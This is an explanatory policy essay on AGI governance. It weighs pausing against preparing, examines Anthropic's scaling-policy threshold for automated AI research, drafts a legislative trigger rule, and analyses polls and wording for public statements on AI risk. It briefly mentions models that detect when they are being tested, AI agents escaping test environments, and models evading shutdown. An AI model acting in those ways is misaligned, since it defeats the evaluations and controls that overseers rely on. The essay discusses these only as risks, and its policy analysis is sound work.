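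The two sides disagree about whether AI has a physical bottleneck, but each is right about a different danger. Training the world's most powerful model will probably require an enormous data centre, which inspectors could find, so chip controls could delay the first superintelligence. They are much less able to stop an existing ability from spreading, because better methods keep reducing the computing power it requires. A government therefore has more reason to follow Aguirre if it is worried about a single uncontrollable system, and more reason to follow Narayanan and Kapoor if it is worried about thousands of criminals with capable models.

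One of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments relies on organisations testing AI in minor roles before trusting it with major ones. Events have weakened this argument, because leading companies use their newest models for their own research before releasing them to customers. Good behaviour in a minor role is also weaker evidence if the model can detect when it is being tested.

Better forecasts alone would not resolve the dispute, because the two sides could agree on the probability of danger and still recommend opposite policies. Aguirre would presumably expect preparation to achieve little against a superintelligence, so he might put its illustrative loss in the dangerous case at 80 or more. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a ban to leak. If a leaky ban meant a loss of 60 in the dangerous case instead of 10, preparing would be better than halting in both cases, with a loss of 40 rather than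 60 in the dangerous case and 5 rather than 40 in the other.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that companies can build it safely. But he wants development to slow down. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and put outside evaluators inside the companies. The laws would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of the most advanced work. A halt would greatly damage his business, so his case against one should be examined carefully.

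Slowing down could be worthwhile if it gave preparations time to take effect. Suppose it raised the loss if progress stalls from 5 to 15, but reduced the damage from dangerous systems from 80 to 40. With a 40% chance of dangerous systems, the expected loss would be 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 40 = 25, compared with 28 for halting and 35 for preparing without slowing down. Whether a slowdown would reduce the damage this much depends on how governments and companies used the extra time.

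### If-then commitments

If-then commitments suit a government or company that cannot yet justify an expensive measure. They were the basis of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. If a model passed a certain level of ability, for example in helping people make biological weapons, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The method works only if evaluators recognise the condition in time, the measure is effective, and the government or company keeps its promise when doing so becomes expensive.

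In February, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its experience with the policy. The company had developed better filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons because of it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months, and governments had started to require developers to publish such frameworks. But the capability levels were far more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Anthropic introduced the safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade others to act.

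Anthropic also changed its promises. Earlier versions of the policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The third version separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace. This may be true, but any company could use the same argument. The public cannot rely much on a promise that the company can rewrite, and a law would be harder to change.

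### What a trigger has to specify

In November 2026 Anthropic reached one of its own thresholds, for AI that automates AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold can be met in two ways. One is for models to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress, if automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and if continuing the trend would probably bring further acceleration.

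The policy defines a doubled rate as making as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would produce in two. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold in one year and 9 × 9 = 81-fold in two. The rate has doubled if a single year produces an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because twice the research effort may not produce twice the progress.

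On 10 November the company reported in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a document published with Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before tentatively concluded that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the document was about a single model, while the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

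There is good reason to let a trigger depend on expected acceleration, because by the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic admitted in a filing on 2 November that it had previously identified an acceleration only afterwards. A trigger that required observation would repeat that delay.

But outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation of acceleration against the result without seeing the forecast. According to Zinner, the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic expects to bring the acceleration, how large it will be, or when it will come. METR saw some of the company's forecasts but could not publish them, because Anthropic redacted them to avoid helping other developers.

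Experts with access to much of the evidence also disagreed about whether the company had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed it, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner reports that figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, but that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. On 6 November, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's published findings that it had been crossed by then. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) treated the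 same findings as a sign that time was running out, although METR's range for the speed-up includes values well below the threshold.

Estimates of how much progress has sped up depend partly on the baseline. Suppose a combined test score rose by 10 points a year until 2024 and by 15 in 2025, and is now rising by 25 a year. Progress is 2.5 times as fast as it was until 2024, but only about 1.7 times as fast as in 2025. Anthropic's policy sets the baseline at the fastest extended progress achieved without significant help from AI. Someone therefore has to decide when that help became significant, and the company should not do so alone. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

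Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. The company plans ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and externally reviewed reports. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications, and the July version of its policy was still in force when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

A legislature that wanted a similar trigger could remove much of this uncertainty with a rule such as:

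1. The regulator measures progress with a published set of tests and compares it with the average rate for 2023 and 2024.
2. The trigger applies if the rate has doubled, or if an independent panel finds at least a 25% chance that it will double within six months.
3. The panel sees the developer's internal forecasts and publishes its own probability and reasons, even if the underlying data stay secret.
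4. If the panel cannot reach a conclusion, the trigger applies for three months while it gathers more evidence.
5. Within 30 days, the developer must log all AI research done by its models and give outside evaluators access to the logs.
6. The duties end if two consecutive reviews put the chance below 10%.

The 25% threshold is a political choice and should depend on what the trigger requires. Using the figures in the first table, preparing is worthwhile once the chance of danger reaches about 8%, but halting is worthwhile only once it reaches 54%. A forecast may therefore be enough to justify requiring developers to keep logs and admit evaluators. If the rule instead ordered a developer to stop training, legislators should set a higher threshold, and they would first need to know how well the less burdensome measures work.

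## Talking to the public about AGI and its risks

A government that wants to pay for emergency drills or slow down AI development has to tell taxpayers what danger it is preparing for. In September 2026, 73% of American adults were already very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But people fear AI for different reasons, and a statement that addresses one fear may not address another.

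### Why the prospect frightens people

Loss of work is the most common fear. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of adults who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. When Anthropic gave 51,993 Americans a list of 20 possible harms, 64% were worried about losing jobs to AI, more than about any other harm, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026). *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, who expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs. A minister who responds to the fear of unemployment by promising growth is therefore telling people something they already believe.

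More people worry about deliberate misuse of AI than about loss of control. In September, 52% of adults said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Anthropic's respondents also worried much more often about crime, surveillance and terrorism than about AI acting on its own. A government that talks only about loss of control will leave out the risk that worries more people.

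Extinction could result from either misuse or loss of control. A terrorist might use a model to design a pathogen, or a system that nobody can shut down might pursue a goal incompatible with human life. These risks call for different precautions, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA to prevent misuse and guarding models inside AI companies to prevent loss of control. An official who mentions extinction without saying how it might happen cannot explain why any particular measure would help.

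Some people are troubled by the thought of no longer being the most capable species, even if the machines are obedient. Better computer security or unemployment benefits would not relieve this fear. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a collection of interviews with users of its Claude models, a South Korean software engineer said, "Humanity has never dealt with something smarter than itself." An Israeli lawyer who saves time by having AI review contracts wondered whether he was losing the ability to read by himself. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents in May 2026 thought AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, while the other 36% thought it would free people to find greater purpose. The exact figure deserves little weight because respondents apparently had no middle option, and the report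 describes them sometimes as US adults and sometimes as US adults who use language models.

Distrust of the companies makes the other fears worse. In September, 45% of adults said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and another 29% said "not so much". Only 15% of the people in Anthropic's large survey trusted AI companies to govern what they build. Most of the audience will discount a developer's assurance that a model is safe if a ministry offers no other evidence.

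Fiction supplies many of the pictures people have in mind. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), examined about 300 works and found four hopes, each paired with a fear:

| Hope | Corresponding fear |
|---|---|
| Living much longer, perhaps for ever | Losing one's humanity in the process |
| A life free of work | Becoming useless |
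| Machines that satisfy every desire | People no longer needing one another |
| Power over enemies | The machines turning on their owners |

The pairs help explain why the same person can be both hopeful and afraid. For example, a machine that does all the work gives people leisure but also makes them unnecessary. In a related survey, Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan described all eight outcomes to 1,078 people in Britain. Only two outcomes, an easier life and a longer one, produced more excitement than concern. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots.

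This does not show that novels and films cause the fear, since writers also draw on worries their readers already have. Journalism contributes too. Bory and colleagues quote a 1993 article, which found that the press of the 1950s and 1960s presented computers as "intelligent brains, smarter than people, unlimited, fast, mysterious, and frightening". In 2024, Bory and colleagues advised that public debate should concentrate on existing systems. That advice is harder to follow now, because some of those systems have since escaped from test environments, and an accurate account of ordinary AI has to include events that used to happen only in films. Films can still mislead people about the risk, though, because their robots often hate people, whereas a real program can do great damage without hating anyone.

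### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic studied why people fear some hazards more than others. *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes two groups of characteristics, and those within each group tend to occur together. The first, "dread," applies to hazards that people feel they can't control, that could kill many people at once, and whose risks fall on people who don't benefit. The second, unfamiliarity, applies to hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by scientists, and slow to show their effects.

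Dread matters more for public opinion. The higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier people consider it and the more strictly they want the government to regulate it. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League's members ranked them 22nd. The experts' judgements followed expected annual deaths.

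AGI has nearly every characteristic on both lists, though Slovic's study was not about AGI. People are likely to worry about it because a few companies decide whether to build it, everyone would bear the consequences, and nobody can directly observe it approaching.

Slovic's findings are not evidence that the public's fear of AGI is exaggerated, as fear of nuclear power arguably was. Experts could say that people overestimated the danger of reactors because they had estimates of how many people reactors kill. Nobody has a reliable estimate for AGI, so experts cannot make the same comparison. A dreaded hazard can also be very dangerous, as nuclear war is.

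Slovic also explained why a small accident can have enormous effects. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody, but it led to much stricter regulation and cost the industry a great deal. People took it as a signal that the operators did not fully understand their own technology. An AI agent breaking out of a test environment is the same kind of signal, even if it does no damage. An agency that reports only "no harm occurred" leaves out what people want to know, which is why the safeguards failed and whether they would fail again with a more capable model.

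### Worry, likelihood and priority

Polls about AI measure at least three things: how worried people are, how likely they think a disaster is, and how important they consider the issue compared with others. Headline writers tend to conflate these, but the three measures give very different results.

| What the question measured | Result | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Worry that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | US adults, poll released 30 September 2026 |
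| Likelihood that AI will cause human extinction | 27% think it likely | 3,008 registered US voters, 29 May to 3 June 2026 |
| Priority among political issues | 6% put AI in their top two | The same 3,008 voters |
| Preference between candidates | 71% prefer those who support stricter AI guardrails | Registered US voters, poll released 29 September 2026 |

The middle two results come from *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). The title refers to the quarter of voters who thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. They make up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. "Don't care" is unfair to them, because a voter who can't pay the rent and can name only two issues may leave out AI and still care about it. People also see little of the danger in their own lives. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and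 Allen, 2026) describes AI as "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory".

The gap between 73% and 27% is partly due to wording, since a person can be concerned about a house fire without thinking one is likely. But the two polls also covered different groups, and warnings about rogue AI agents spread in the months between them, so some people may have changed their minds.

The 71% comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published five weeks before the midterm elections. It shows which position voters like, not how many would switch parties over it. In the same poll, 42% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 29% the Republicans, while 16% had no opinion, compared with at most 6% on each of the other six issues. Many voters have evidently not connected AI with party politics yet, and a serious accident could change that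 quickly.

Poll questions that include a trade-off are better evidence for a legislator. In the September poll of adults, 91% thought it important to establish guardrails, but they could agree to that without giving anything up. Support was nearly as high, at 86%, for making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In another October poll, reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% said that development was "too fast".

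GovAI's *Appendix C* reports a 2018 survey in which respondents estimated the likelihood of 15 global risks. Harmful consequences of AI tied for last place, with an average estimate of 45%. Since even the lowest-ranked risks were rated close to even odds, the answers are more useful as a ranking than as probabilities. AI has probably moved up such rankings since. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports a Chapman University survey in which Americans feared what AI might do to politics or the economy more than they feared climate change or cyberterrorism. However, that survey measured fear rather than how likely people thought the risks were, so the two results don't form a trend.

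The best trend data come from the Pew Research Center, which has repeatedly asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In Pew's *Wave 195* (2026), a survey of 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, 52% were more concerned and only 9% were more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, despite three years of rapid progress in AI. But the share who think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

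### What company staff expect and the public does not

For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked the public and Anthropic's staff mostly the same questions. They found that 91% of the staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Most of the staff also think AI will be able to do at least four-fifths of their present work by then, but only 5% of American workers think so about theirs.

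A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that it surveyed 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August. The two groups had similar views of what AI can do today. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment. The groups disagreed about how fast AI will improve and how much time it saves. Among people who use AI at work, 26% of the public said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of the staff. When the researchers put the answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff, and beliefs about time savings contributed most to that gap.

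Anyone drafting a public statement about AGI should consider how capable the audience expects AI to become. A worker who expects AI to do a quarter of her job in 2030 will think a warning about mass unemployment is exaggerated, even if it seems obvious to the engineer who wrote it. She needs to see what AI can do in her own occupation, such as a task that a model failed last year and now finishes in a fraction of the time she takes. Explaining the economics of automation again won't help, because she already accepts the economics.

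The staff may be wrong. They see unreleased models, which is a reason to take them seriously. But people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join an AI company, and many of the staff will become rich if it does.

### What experts' warnings have added

Two public warnings in 2023 made it acceptable for politicians to discuss human extinction from AI. In March, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

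The one-sentence format let people who disagreed about almost everything else sign the same text. It also left out how AI might cause extinction, how likely this was and what anyone should do. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) records the objections. Some critics pointed out that several signatories ran AI companies and could have paused on their own, and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the statement "openly regulatory interference". Nearly all the critics complained that the warnings neglected the harm AI was already doing. The public was more sympathetic. In an online survey of 2,407 Americans, 59% supported the warnings.

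Pew's surveys found that concern rose sharply in the same months, but they cannot establish that the warnings caused the increase. ChatGPT had appeared two weeks before the December 2022 survey, and millions of people tried it over the next six months.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. A ban would have cost the leading companies a great deal, and their chief executives, who had signed the sentence about extinction, did not sign this statement. Supporters ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that 63% of Americans already supported a ban on smarter-than-human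 AI in 2023.

The group also published a poll of 2,000 US adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025 (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute reported that two-thirds thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity". The question assumed that developers built it without proper safeguards, and "likely" meant a chance of at least 61%. Someone who expects good safeguards could give that answer and still be optimistic. Newspapers that omit the condition present support for safeguards as a prediction of disaster.

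In autumn 2026, warnings increasingly came from inside the companies. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. The Associated Press reported that the three disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These reports are more specific than the 2023 statement because they concern existing models and a decision that somebody has to make soon. But the public cannot examine the models, "many employees" is vague, and a dispute about a dismissal is poor evidence of how dangerous a system is. A government could respond to such a report by sending evaluators to test the models and publishing their findings.

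### Whether the label changes the reaction

Officials often assume that a milder word will calm people. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested ten names for automated decision-making systems. Each of 397 participants, most in Britain, saw and rated one name. They considered "artificial intelligence" more humanlike than most of the alternatives, and less controllable than a "computer", "computer program" or "robot". The name explained about 14% of the variation in how controllable people thought the system was.

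The system's name did not significantly affect participants' judgments of whether it could beat a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that comparing a machine with a person may lead people to think of every machine as "not a human". If so, the label might matter less for AGI, which most writers define by comparing it with humans.

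In a second experiment, 622 people read about a decision at work. Most were told that a machine, described by one of six names, had made it, and the rest that a human manager had. Overall, people trusted a machine more when it was called an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence", and considered its decisions fairer. But the effect depended on the task, and no name was reassuring in every case. The "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of the six when it evaluated an employee's performance and the worst when it assigned maintenance work.

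Describing AI in humanlike terms seems to affect public opinion less than critics fear. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants answered questions before and after reading realistic passages about AI. The wording had only modest immediate effects on their opinions, including on whether humans risk losing control. However, years of exposure to such language might have larger effects than one passage.

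No published experiment of this kind seems to have tested the labels "AGI" or "superintelligence". Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines about catastrophe instead. A useful experiment would give all participants the same description of a system, vary whether it is called "AGI", "superintelligence", "advanced AI" or nothing, and measure worry, perceived likelihood and priority separately. Until someone runs it, nobody can say whether replacing "AGI" in a press release would calm readers, alarm them or make no difference. The better reason to replace the term is that readers cannot tell what it means.

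### Writing an official statement

Suppose a health ministry has drafted this sentence: "AGI poses profound risks, and the government is taking them seriously." A patient who reads it learns that the government is worried, but not about what. The ministry can improve it in five steps:

1. Name the capability, meaning what the system can do.
2. Name the harm, including who would suffer it.
3. Give the probability and the period it covers, and say who disputes it and why.
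4. Say what the government is doing, by what date, and what it has not yet done.
5. Tell readers what they can do, if there is anything.

With invented figures, the result might be:

> Some AI models can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems. Criminals could use one to lock a hospital's records and delay operations. Our security agency estimates a 20% chance that this will happen to at least one hospital next year. Two of its outside advisers think the estimate is too high, because most gangs still lack the skill to get past a hospital's backups. Every hospital must practise working without computers by 1 March, but a third have not started. We ask everyone to keep a list of their medicines at home.

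The new version is much longer, but the additions are useful. It explains why experts disagree, so readers can judge the disagreement for themselves, which they couldn't do if it only said "experts disagree". Admitting that a third of the hospitals have not started is uncomfortable for the minister, but it will make the rest of the statement more believable to people who distrust institutions.

Extinction is harder, because no agency can calculate the chance. The ministry should say so and then report what informed people think. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A statement could read:

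> Some scientists fear that a future AI system could escape human control and cause human extinction. Nobody can calculate the chance, because nothing like it has happened before. In a 2023 survey, more than a third of AI researchers put the chance at 10% or more. Others consider the danger speculative. From June, inspectors will test whether the most capable models can evade being shut down, and we will publish the results.

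Ridiculing people's fears about AGI is a mistake. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The joke gave listeners no reason to think the danger was remote except that he found it silly. If an official talks like this and later has to announce a precaution, the public will find her hard to believe.

Alarmism is the opposite fault. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans believed that AI could destroy humanity, but people can believe this without being terrified. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens to choose any number of words to describe how they felt about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned". Most people are not panicking, so a ministry that begins with "Do not panic" may make them wonder whether it knows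 of a danger they don't.

A label can also make an official text promotional. *'Artificial' or 'super'?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations, "It's not fake. It's actually amazing," when he proposed renaming AI. Under the order that followed, a federal warning about a faulty benefits calculator would have to call it "Super Intelligence", praising the calculator when readers need to know about its defect.

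The ministry should test its statement before publishing it. The supplement to FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a test of five definitions of AI on 250 people recruited online. Participants defined AI in their own words, answered nine questions that measured their understanding, and then saw one of the definitions, chosen at random. The ministry could similarly show each reader one of two drafts of its hospital notice and ask what they think the 20% means. Some will probably think it is the chance that their own hospital will be attacked. In a country with 500 hospitals, if the criminals hit only one, that chance is about 1 in 2,500, and the notice should give that figure too.
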